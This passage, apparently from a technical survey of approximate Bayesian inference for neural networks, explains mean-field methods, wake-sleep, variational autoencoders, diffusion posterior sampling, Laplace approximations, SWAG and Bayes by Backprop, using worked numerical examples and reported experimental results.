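Strong dependence between units makes these runs slow. In the fever example, a chain that starts at "A alone" can reach "B alone" only by passing through "both". If each infection had a prior probability of 0.001, B would turn on only about once in 1,000 visits to B.

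*Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks* (Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1996) replaces sampling with a factorised $q$. For each example, the method adjusts the probability of each hidden unit until the bound stops rising, and then moves the weights up the gradient of the bound. One complication is that the ELBO contains the average of $\ln(1+e^{a})$, where $a$ is the total input to a unit, and computing it exactly would mean going through every setting of the unit's parents. The paper therefore adds a second bound, valid for any $\xi$:

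$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{a})\big] \le \xi\,\mathbb{E}[a] + \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\xi a} + e^{(1-\xi)a}\big].$$

The averages on the right are products of simple factors, and a one-dimensional search finds the best $\xi$. When $a$ is a standard Gaussian, the exact value is 0.806 and the bound gives 0.818.

Saul and colleagues checked the method on 10,000 random networks with layers of 2, 4 and 6 units, small enough for exact enumeration. The bound on the log-likelihood was off by 1.6% on average. But the weights and biases lay between $-1$ and $1$, so no unit came close to following a logical rule like the fever unit's. They warn that mean-field fits can't capture logical constraints or strong correlations.

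For a more realistic test, they trained one network for each handwritten digit, each on 700 images of 8 by 8 pixels, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network gave the highest bound. The error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation.

### Wake-sleep

Mean-field inference repeats its search for every example. The Helmholtz machine avoids this with a second set of weights, called recognition weights, that turn an observation into a distribution over hidden units in one upward pass. *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) describes an algorithm that trains both sets of weights in two alternating phases.

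In the wake phase, the algorithm uses the recognition weights to sample hidden states for a real example, layer by layer. Each generative weight, from unit $k$ to unit $j$ below it, then changes in proportion to $s_k(s_j - p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that $j$ is on under the generative weights. In the sleep phase, the algorithm uses the generative weights to produce a synthetic example from the top down. The hidden states that produced this example are known, so the recognition weights can be trained to recover them with the update $s_j(s_k - q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the probability that $k$ is on under the recognition weights.

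The sleep phase never needs the posterior, but it minimises the KL divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order to the ELBO. For the feverish patient, it would give each infection a probability of 0.526. The patient would have a fever but no infection in 22% of wake-phase samples, which would train the fever unit to turn on without a cause. Early in training, the examples the model generates look little like the real data.

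Hinton, Dayan and colleagues call the restriction to independent units potentially very serious. They argue that it isn't fatal because the wake phase favours generative weights whose posterior is nearly factorised. On a toy problem with images of horizontal or vertical bars, the remaining KL divergence was only 0.08 bits after two million examples. On handwritten digits, wake-sleep made 4.8% errors, about the same as mean-field learning.

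### Contrastive divergence and deep belief networks

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the posterior over the hidden units is exact and cheap, and the obstacle is the free-running average. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) replaces the objective with one whose gradient is easier to approximate. In the usual one-step version, the computer sets the observed units to a training example $x$, samples the hidden units $h$, samples new observed units $x'$ from $h$, and computes the hidden probabilities $h'$ for $x'$. The update for each weight is proportional to

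$$x_i h_j - x'_i h'_j .$$

For 784 observed and 500 hidden units, this takes about 1.2 million multiplications per example, but the result only approximates the gradient of the likelihood. A chain that starts at the data and takes one step seldom reaches distant regions where the model has put too much probability, so training may leave that probability in place.

*A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (Hinton and colleagues, 2006) used these machines to build deep directed models. The key idea was a "complementary prior", which cancels explaining away. Take a layer of sigmoid units with hidden parents $h$, and let $w_i$ be the vector of weights into observed unit $i$:

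$$p(x \mid h) = \prod_i \frac{e^{x_i(b_i + w_i\cdot h)}}{1+e^{b_i + w_i\cdot h}}, \qquad p(h) \propto e^{a\cdot h}\prod_i\big(1+e^{b_i+w_i\cdot h}\big).$$

When we multiply the two, the denominators cancel. The posterior is proportional to $e^{a\cdot h + \sum_i x_i w_i \cdot h}$, which is a product with one factor for each hidden unit. This prior is the distribution a restricted Boltzmann machine gives its own hidden units.

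The algorithm trains one restricted machine on the data, freezes its weights, and trains a second machine on the hidden states that the first one infers. The second machine replaces the first one's $p(h)$. With $q(h)$ and $p(x \mid h)$ frozen, only the average of $\log p(h)$ in the ELBO can change, so a better model of the hidden states raises the bound. But the new prior is no longer complementary, so the upward pass becomes an approximation. After a final adjustment with a variant of wake-sleep, a network with three hidden layers was a very good generative model of handwritten digits and their labels.

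### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling's variational autoencoder (2013) uses one bound to train both the generative network and the recognition network. In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) independently developed the same approach for models with several layers of Gaussian hidden states.

The generative network, or decoder, computes $p(x \mid z)$ from a hidden vector $z$ whose prior is a standard Gaussian. The inference network, or encoder, takes $x$ and computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each entry of $z$. These define a Gaussian $q(z \mid x)$ with independent entries, and the ELBO becomes

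$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \tfrac12\sum_j\big(1+\log\sigma_j^2-\mu_j^2-\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The first part measures how well the decoder reconstructs $x$ from $z$. The sum is minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior.

The problem is to find how the first part changes with the encoder's weights, since those weights determine the distribution from which $z$ comes. The general formula for such gradients multiplies $\log p(x \mid z)$ by the gradient of $\log q(z \mid x)$, and Kingma and Welling found it too noisy to be practical. Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, is to draw $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and set

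$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon .$$

All the randomness is now in $\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on any weights. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, $z$ is a differentiable function of the encoder's output, so backpropagation works as usual.

Suppose we want the gradient of the average of $z^2$ with respect to $\mu$, where $z$ has mean $\mu = 10$ and variance 1. The answer is 20. The general formula averages $z^2(z-\mu)$, which has the right mean but a variance of 11,415. The trick averages $2z$, whose variance is 4, so it needs nearly 3,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

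A training step takes a batch of images, runs the encoder on each, draws one $\varepsilon$ per image, and runs the decoder on the resulting $z$. It then adds the two parts of the ELBO and updates both networks by backpropagation. Kingma and Welling found that one sample per image is enough with batches of 100. In every experiment, their method reached a better bound than wake-sleep, and did so faster. Unlike their method, wake-sleep also works with discrete hidden states, where small changes in the encoder's output can't move $z$ smoothly.

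### Gaps, collapse and tighter bounds

The ELBO of a variational autoencoder can be lower than the log evidence for two reasons. The approximation gap arises because even the best Gaussian may not match the posterior. The amortisation gap arises because the same encoder is used for all images and may not output the best Gaussian for each one. For example, let $z$ be a single number with a standard normal prior, let $x$ equal $z$ plus noise of variance 1, and observe $x = 2$. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5, so the approximation gap is zero. An encoder that gives the correct variance but a mean of 0.5 has an amortisation gap of 0.25.

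A single pass through the encoder is fast, but its inferences may be inaccurate for images outside the training set. Rezende and colleagues had to add noise to the encoder's inputs and samples during training to reduce this error. Another method starts from the encoder's output and improves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image with a few gradient steps, which is slower. A more flexible $q$, such as a Gaussian passed through a normalising flow, reduces the approximation gap.

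Posterior collapse is a different failure, in which $q(z \mid x)$ equals the prior for every $x$, so the hidden state carries no information about $x$. If a decoder can model the images well without $z$, as an autoregressive decoder often can, using $z$ adds a KL penalty with little benefit. Collapse can occur even with exact inference. Suppose $x = cz$ plus noise with variance fixed at 1, while the data have mean zero and variance 0.8. The evidence is highest at $c = 0$, where $z$ has no effect. If the data variance is 1.5 instead, the best $c^2$ is 0.5, so $x$ depends on $z$.

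Collapse can also start early in training, when the decoder hardly uses $z$ and the quickest way to raise the ELBO is to shrink the KL term. Common fixes are to give that term a small weight at first, exempt a minimum amount of KL divergence from the penalty, or weaken the decoder. While the weight is below 1, the objective may exceed the log evidence, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

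Yuri Burda, Roger Grosse and Ruslan Salakhutdinov proposed a tighter bound in 2015, the importance-weighted bound. It draws $K$ samples from $q$ and averages their weights inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k)}{q(z_k\mid x)}\right].$$

With $K = 1$ this bound is the ELBO, and it never falls as $K$ grows. Whether it approaches the log evidence depends on $q$. The mean-field fit to the fever example never samples "B alone", so every sample has a weight of exactly 0.1 and the bound stays at $\ln 0.1$ for any $K$. The product of the separate posterior probabilities, 0.526 each, has a worse ELBO of $-3.38$ with the sigmoid fever unit. But it gives every explanation some probability, and 100 samples bring its bound to within about 0.005 of the log evidence.

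### Diffusion models fix the inference process

Diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, avoid training an encoder. Their hidden states are noisier and noisier copies of the image $x$. At noise level $t$,

$$x_t = e^{-t}x + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. This formula is the inference process, and the designer chooses it before training. There is no encoder to have an amortisation gap, and the hidden states can't collapse. The ELBO still applies, but training changes only the generative process, which must learn to reverse the noising.

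To do so, a network learns to predict the clean image from a noisy one. Its ideal output is the average $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t]$ over all the images that could have produced $x_t$. This average determines the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = \frac{e^{-t}\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid x_t]-x_t}{1-e^{-2t}} .$$

To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and takes many small steps that follow the score and add fresh noise. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) explain that if a network of moderate size approximates the scores well at every noise level, sampling takes polynomial time, even when the distribution has many separate peaks. However, each hidden state is as large as the image, and generation takes many passes through the network.

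### Conditioning on a measurement

Many applications need an image that agrees with a measurement $y = Ax + \text{noise}$, where $A$ is a known matrix. The measurement may be the visible part of a damaged photograph or the signal from an MRI scanner. The task is to sample from $p(x \mid y)$, with the diffusion model as the prior. The score then gains the extra term $\nabla\log p(y \mid x_t)$, where

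$$p(y \mid x_t) = \int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x_t)\,dx .$$

This integral runs over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, so the hard posterior has come back.

Diffusion posterior sampling, a popular heuristic that Hyungjin Chung and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the integral with the likelihood at the single average image $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x_t]$. Suppose the "image" is one number, either $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and we measure $y = 1$ with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At $x_t = 0$ the average image is 0, which is not a possible image. The exact $p(y \mid x_t)$ is half the likelihood's peak value, while the heuristic gives $e^{-50}$ of the peak, and its push towards $1$ is 100 times too strong.

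Gupta and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no method can be both fast and accurate for every prior. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses a prior over pairs $(s, f(s))$, where $s$ is a random string of bits and $f$ is one-way. Generating a pair is easy, but sampling from the posterior given a measurement of $f(s)$ would reveal an $s$ that produces it, and so invert $f$.

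The proof must also ensure that a network can compute the scores, because otherwise the hardness might come from computing them. Each bit of $f(s)$ therefore determines the position of a fine grid of points under a Gaussian curve. Heavy noise blurs the two possible grids into the same curve, which makes the scores simple. At low noise, the grid's position is easy to identify.

If some one-way function on $m$ bits takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling can take time exponential in the number $m$ of measurements. Rejection sampling, which generates images until one matches the measurements $y$, is then close to the best possible method in general.

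Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, give a simpler proof of hardness that also uses Boltzmann machines. Let the prior be $d$ independent fair coins with values $1$ and $-1$, so that the ideal denoiser has a simple formula for each coin. A noisy measurement of $Ax$ multiplies the prior by $e^{-x^\top Q x/2}$, up to a linear term in the exponent, where $Q$ is $A^\top A$ divided by the noise variance. The posterior is then a Boltzmann machine, and a suitable $A$ can give it any connections we choose. Long and Servedio's theorem about sampling from restricted Boltzmann machines therefore applies here too.

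### Guarantees from 2025

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) shows that posterior sampling is possible in polynomial time under weaker accuracy requirements. The method starts from a sample that fits the measurement under a plain Gaussian prior, then moves it slowly through the posteriors for less and less noisy versions of the real prior. For a smooth prior and a convex measurement penalty, the final distribution is close in KL divergence to the posterior under a slightly noised prior. It is also close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between two distributions' scores.

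Fisher divergence depends on the shape of each peak but hardly on how much probability the peak has. For example, if two Gaussian peaks of variance 1 lie 20 apart, a mixture with equal weights and one with weights 0.9999 and 0.0001 have a Fisher divergence below $10^{-15}$, while the KL divergence from the equal mixture to the unequal one is 3.9. The guarantee about the noised prior is meant to control the weights, but it does so only as well as the noised prior allows. In the one-way function example, enough noise makes all strings $s$ equally likely, so the guarantee doesn't help find the right one. The proved rate is also slow. To cut the bound on the Fisher divergence by a factor of ten, the algorithm must move about 50 billion times more slowly.

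Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, instead restrict the prior. If the prior is strongly log-concave, its score is smooth enough and the network is accurate enough, their algorithm samples close to the true posterior in polynomial time. Real images don't have a log-concave distribution, so they also consider priors that are nearly log-concave only in a neighbourhood of a typical image. The algorithm then needs a rough first estimate of the image, such as one from an older MRI reconstruction method, and samples from the posterior given both the estimate and the measurement. Even a simplified form of the one-way function example becomes easy if the estimate is accurate enough to identify $s$. Xun and colleagues suggest that finding the right neighbourhood may be the only hard part of posterior sampling.

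## What does a Gaussian fitted around one trained network capture?

Training ends near a peak of the posterior over the weights but doesn't measure the peak's width. The Laplace approximation estimates the width from the curvature at the peak and fits a Gaussian of that width there. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to the 18th century and its use in neural networks to David MacKay.

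### From a peak to a Gaussian

Let $L(w) = -\log\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]$, which is the usual training loss with a penalty on large weights. Near a peak $w^*$ of the posterior, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $w^*$. There is no first-order term because the slope at a peak is zero. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, so the expansion turns it into a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The integral of a Gaussian is known, which gives an estimate of the evidence for $d$ weights:

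$$p(D) \approx p(D\mid w^*)\,p(w^*)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}(\det H)^{-1/2}.$$

Take the network $w_1 w_2 x$, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight, noise of variance 1, and one observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 1$. The posterior has two peaks, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which give the same function. At each peak, $H$ has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the fitted Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 0.5. The formula gives an evidence of 0.0445, below the 0.0857 from numerical integration, mostly because it covers only one of the two peaks. Doubling the formula's result gives 0.089, which is 4% too high.

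### MacKay's evidence framework

In the early 1990s, MacKay used this estimate to choose settings that people otherwise find by trial and error, such as the number of hidden units and the strength of the weight penalty. His *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* splits the evidence into the likelihood of the best fit and an "Occam factor", which penalises flexible models. For one weight with a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior has width 6 and the posterior has width 0.06, the factor is 0.01. Adding that weight then raises the evidence only if it increases the likelihood of the best fit more than 100-fold.

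The same reasoning sets the penalty. Let $\alpha$ be one over the prior variance of the weights, and let $\lambda_i$ be the curvatures of the data part of the loss along its principal directions. MacKay defines an effective number of weights,

$$\gamma = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha},$$

and shows that the evidence is highest when

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\|w^*\|^2}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{N-\gamma}.$$

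A direction that the data constrain tightly, with $\lambda_i = 99\alpha$, adds 0.99 to $\gamma$, and a direction that the data don't constrain adds nothing. Suppose the squared errors on 100 examples sum to 80 and $\gamma$ is 20. The estimated noise variance is then $80/(100-20) = 1$ rather than $80/100 = 0.8$, because the fit has absorbed some of the noise. In practice, one alternates between training the weights and updating the two constants. MacKay later listed the advantages over tuning on held-out data: all the data can be used for training, the objective isn't noisy, and its gradient allows many constants to be tuned at once.

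To test the framework, MacKay trained a hundred networks of varying complexity on the same data. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error, but the evidence correlated very well with test error. The correlation was much poorer when a single penalty applied to all the weights, so the evidence may be a less reliable guide in current practice, where a single penalty is the usual choice.

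### Shrinking the curvature matrix

For the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, $H$ has about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ entries, or 500 terabytes at 32 bits each. Inverting it would take about $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training also rarely stops exactly at a peak, and away from a peak the curvature can be negative in some directions, which no Gaussian can match.

The Gauss–Newton matrix solves the problem of negative curvature. Let $J_i$ be the vector of derivatives of the network's output on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and let $e_i$ be the error on that example. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the data part of the Hessian is

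$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \Big(J_i J_i^\top - e_i \nabla^2 f_i\Big).$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first term, which never has negative curvature. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, note that dropping the second term is exact only if the network fits the data perfectly or is linear in its weights. In the two-weight example, the fit is imperfect, with an error of 1 at the peak. The Gauss–Newton version of $H$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the two weights become negatively correlated, with variance $2/3$ each.

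This matrix is as large as the Hessian, so a large network needs a further simplification. The smallest approximation keeps only the diagonal, with one number per weight, and so treats the weights as independent. Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) treats the layers as independent but keeps some correlation within each layer. For a layer with input vector $a$, let $g$ be the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of the matrix is an average of Kronecker products of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$, which KFAC replaces with the Kronecker product of their separate averages. In a layer that connects 512 units to 512 others, the full block has $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ entries, while the two factors have about 524,000 in total and can be inverted separately.

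Daxberger and colleagues compared these forms on a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. The log predictive density was $-0.302$ for the diagonal form, $-0.282$ for KFAC and $-0.285$ for the full Gauss–Newton matrix. The full matrix was better at recognising images from other data sets but took twice as long to make predictions.

Another way to save memory is to treat only some of the weights as uncertain, such as those in the last layer. ResNet-18's last layer has 5,130 weights when there are ten classes, so its full matrix takes about 100 megabytes. A subnetwork method uses the weights with the largest estimated variances anywhere in the network and fixes the rest at their trained values. With the same curvature matrix and a linearised network, fixing weights can never raise the variance of the output, so the uncertainty is too low wherever the fixed weights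 matter.

### Why people linearise the network

The obvious way to predict, averaging the network's outputs over weights drawn from the Gaussian, can be much less accurate than using the trained weights alone. Immer and colleagues found that a trained network was 80.9% accurate on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging over draws from a Gaussian with KFAC curvature for all the weights reduced the accuracy to 21.7%, where guessing would give 10%.

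They got 81.4% from the same Gaussian by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)^\top (w - w^*).$$

Here $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights, though not in $x$, so the output is Gaussian with mean $f(x, w^*)$ and variance $J(x)^\top \Sigma\, J(x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. Immer and colleagues argue that predicting with this linearised model is the consistent choice, because the Gauss–Newton matrix is its exact curvature.

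The two-weight network shows why sampling goes wrong. At the peak $(1, 1)$, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same small amount $t$ leaves the linearised output unchanged. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore finds no information from the data in that direction, and the Gaussian is as wide there as the prior. But the real output is $(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$, which falls as $t$ grows. The predictions at $x = 1$ are:

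| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Gauss–Newton, linearised network | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gauss–Newton, original network | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Diagonal Gauss–Newton, linearised network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only $w_1$ uncertain, linearised network | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Large networks have many more such directions. With 50,000 training images and ten outputs, the data can constrain at most 500,000 directions of the linearised model. In the other 10.7 million directions of ResNet-18's weight space, the Gaussian is as wide as the prior, so a random draw moves a long way along all of them at once.

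Linearised predictions had a higher calibration error than the trained network in the CIFAR-10 test, 0.084 against 0.066. Linearising also requires the derivatives $J(x)$ for every new input, except in the last-layer version, where the network is already linear in the uncertain weights.

For a classifier, one more step turns the Gaussian output into a probability. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, called this "moderation". With two classes, a common approximation for an output with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ is

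$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With $\mu = 3$, the probability is 0.95 if $s^2 = 0$ and 0.80 if $s^2 = 9$. Moderation moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so with two classes it changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) credits the linearised Laplace approximation to a 2019 paper by Andrew Foong and colleagues, which proposed it to correct severe underfitting. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which models the forces between atoms, still samples the original network, using a diagonal matrix over all the weights.

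### Tests of the Laplace approximation

Daxberger and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation with other methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They recommend treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain, with KFAC curvature. This usually beat treating all the weights as uncertain because it underfitted less. They also tested a last-layer version that makes less confident predictions and uses a full matrix built from the gradients on the training labels. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from three other data sets. Separation is the chance, in per cent, that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random image from the other data set.

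| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images (%) | Separation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 76.1 | 92.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4 | 94.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8 | 88.7 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 69.4 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| Laplace, recommended version | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Laplace, cautious version | 55.7 | 92.4 |

Both Laplace versions made the network less confident on unfamiliar images but hardly improved its ability to tell them from familiar ones. Their scores on that task differed from the single network's by no more than the reported error of about 0.5 points. On ordinary test images, the recommended version had the lowest calibration error of all the methods and kept the trained network's accuracy. It added almost no computation to training or prediction, while the ensemble, variational inference and MCMC needed two to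 five times as much as a single network.

A second set of tests used five tasks in which the data change between training and use, such as finding tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. The last-layer Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the trained network, and roughly level with ensembles and with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's outputs by a single number. Both Laplace and temperature scaling tuned one number on the same validation data, the prior variance for Laplace and the temperature for temperature scaling, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning rather than from the shape of the posterior. Changing the prior variance after training also changes the posterior, so the trained weights are no longer exactly at a peak of the posterior that the Gaussian is meant to approximate.

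Recent comparisons with sampling are less favourable to the Laplace approximation. Sommer and Rügamer report that a single MCMC chain achieved a higher log predictive density than the approximation on a small regression task, with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units. They also cite a 2026 experiment on ResNet-18 in which sampling achieved both higher log predictive density and higher accuracy. Their paper argues for sampling, but the ResNet-18 result matters because the Laplace approximation's main advantage had been that it could handle networks of that size.

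### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian without computing any curvature. It continues training a trained network at a constant learning rate and saves the weights at regular intervals. The mean of the Gaussian is the average of these snapshots. The covariance is the average of two matrices. One is diagonal and contains the variance of each weight across the snapshots. The other is computed from the deviations of the last $K$ snapshots and captures correlations between weights. With $K = 20$, storing these deviations for ResNet-18 takes about 0.9 gigabytes.

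The path of gradient descent carries information about the posterior because noise from the random batches keeps it moving around the bottom of the loss. For a single weight, suppose $h$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, $s^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weight settles into a distribution with variance of about $\eta s^2/(2h)$, while the posterior variance is about $1/(Nh)$ for $N$ examples. The two agree only if $\eta = 2/(Ns^2)$. Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance of the snapshots but leaves the posterior unchanged, so the learning rate partly determines how uncertain SWAG appears. Daxberger and colleagues had to search over learning rates in two rounds to find a good one for CIFAR-10.

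SWAG and the Laplace approximation also differ in directions where the loss is flat for every example. The gradient along them is zero and the snapshots hardly move, so SWAG's Gaussian is narrow there, while a Laplace approximation that uses the Gauss–Newton matrix is as wide as the prior. SWAG's narrower Gaussian may be why it can average the outputs of the original network without collapsing. In the tests by Daxberger and colleagues, SWAG saved 40 snapshots and averaged 30 draws per prediction, so prediction took more than ten times as much computation as with a single network.

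### Other modes and flat valleys

Both methods describe the posterior only near a single trained network, so neither can represent other modes that encode different functions. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls the Laplace approximation a pragmatic local estimate and notes that its Gaussian shape comes from truncating the Taylor expansion, not from evidence that the posterior is Gaussian. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that train several full networks and so reach several modes. Fitting a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble combines the two approaches. When SWAG is used to fit the Gaussians, the method is called MultiSWAG.

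A Gaussian can also poorly approximate the posterior around the mode it is fitted to. Immer and colleagues examined a classifier with only two weights, a slope and a bias. The data allowed only positive slopes, but the posterior was skewed, and the symmetric Gaussian extended to negative slopes. Some of its draws therefore gave classifiers that reversed the two classes.

Because neural networks are singular, the Gaussian need not become more accurate as data accumulate, although MacKay expected it to. With the same priors but 100 observations of $y = 0$ at $x = 1$, the posterior for the network $w_1 w_2 x$ has a single peak, at $(0, 0)$. The data contribute no curvature there, so the Laplace approximation gives each weight its prior variance of 1, and would do so even after a million observations. Sampling weights from this Gaussian gives the output at $x = 1$ a variance of 1, while the linearised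 network gives it a variance of 0 because both derivatives are zero at the peak. The exact variance is about 0.007. The evidence formula gives the full likelihood of the zero function, with no Occam penalty. The exact evidence is 24% of that likelihood after 100 observations, and the percentage keeps falling as more arrive.

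## How does variational inference work for weights, and what does it lose?

The Laplace approximation measures the posterior's width only after training has settled on one set of weights. Variational inference trains the width along with the weights. It starts from a family of simple distributions $q(w)$, usually Gaussians with a separate mean and variance for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The quantity it maximises is the ELBO, the same lower bound on the log evidence that trains models with hidden states:

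$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data, and the second penalizes differences between $q$ and the prior. If a weight doesn't affect the fit, its optimal distribution is the prior.

### Weights as a message

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, reached this objective by treating training as a compression problem. In their setup, a sender has a training set and a receiver has only its inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its error on each example, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. A complicated network makes small errors but takes many bits to describe, so the best network is the one that minimizes the total length of the message.

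Imprecise weights should take fewer bits to send, and the "bits back" argument shows how many. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise weight from $q$ and transmits it in a code designed for the prior $p$. Once the receiver has reconstructed the outputs, it can rerun the training algorithm to obtain the same $q$, then use $q$ and the weight to recover the sender's random bits. These bits are subtracted from the message length, so the average net length is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this coding scheme back to Wallace in 1990.

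For example, take a standard Gaussian prior and a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 under $q$. Sending the weight to the nearest 0.001 takes 12.2 bits on average, but the receiver recovers 11.0 of them, so the net message length is 1.2 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the net length is 6.6 bits.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on only 105 molecules, with 128 measurements each, using a network with 521 weights. They divided the test error by the error from always guessing the mean. This ratio was 0.967 with no penalty on the weights, 0.317 with carefully tuned ordinary weight decay, and 0.286 with their method. But they had to start their method's weight penalty at a twentieth of its proper value and raise it slowly. With the full penalty from the beginning, the network learned to ignore its inputs and predict the mean. This useless solution also had the lowest value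 of the full objective of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment".

### Bayes by Backprop

Hinton and van Camp could compute the average error exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, replaced the exact calculation with sampling, which works for almost any network. On a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights, his method reduced the error rate on phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from 27.1% with ordinary training to 23.8%. It didn't need held-out data to decide when to stop training, but it took 384 passes through the training set instead of 44.

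Graves approximated one of the gradients, the one for the variances, by using squared first derivatives instead of second derivatives. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed this approximation with the reparameterisation trick from variational autoencoders. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ that sets the standard deviation through $\sigma = \log(1+e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. Each training step goes as follows:

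1. Draw $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, separately for each weight.
2. Set $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Compute $f = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D\mid w)$, which is a one-sample estimate of minus the ELBO.
4. Use backpropagation to find $\partial f/\partial w$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to the sampled weights.
5. Compute the gradients
$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}.$$
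6. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small step against their gradients.

With $M$ batches of data, the loss for each batch includes only part of the KL term, for example $1/M$ of it, because the sender transmits the weights only once for the whole data set. The prior can be any distribution whose density a computer can evaluate, since step 3 needs only $\log p(w)$.

This freedom mattered when Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 1,200 units on the MNIST digits. With a Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop had an error of 2.04%, worse than the 1.88% of plain gradient descent. With a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one, the error fell to 1.32%, about the same as dropout at 1.36%. Most of the weights carried almost no information about the data, since setting 75% of them to zero after training did not change the error, and setting 95% to zero raised it only from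 1.24% to 1.29%.

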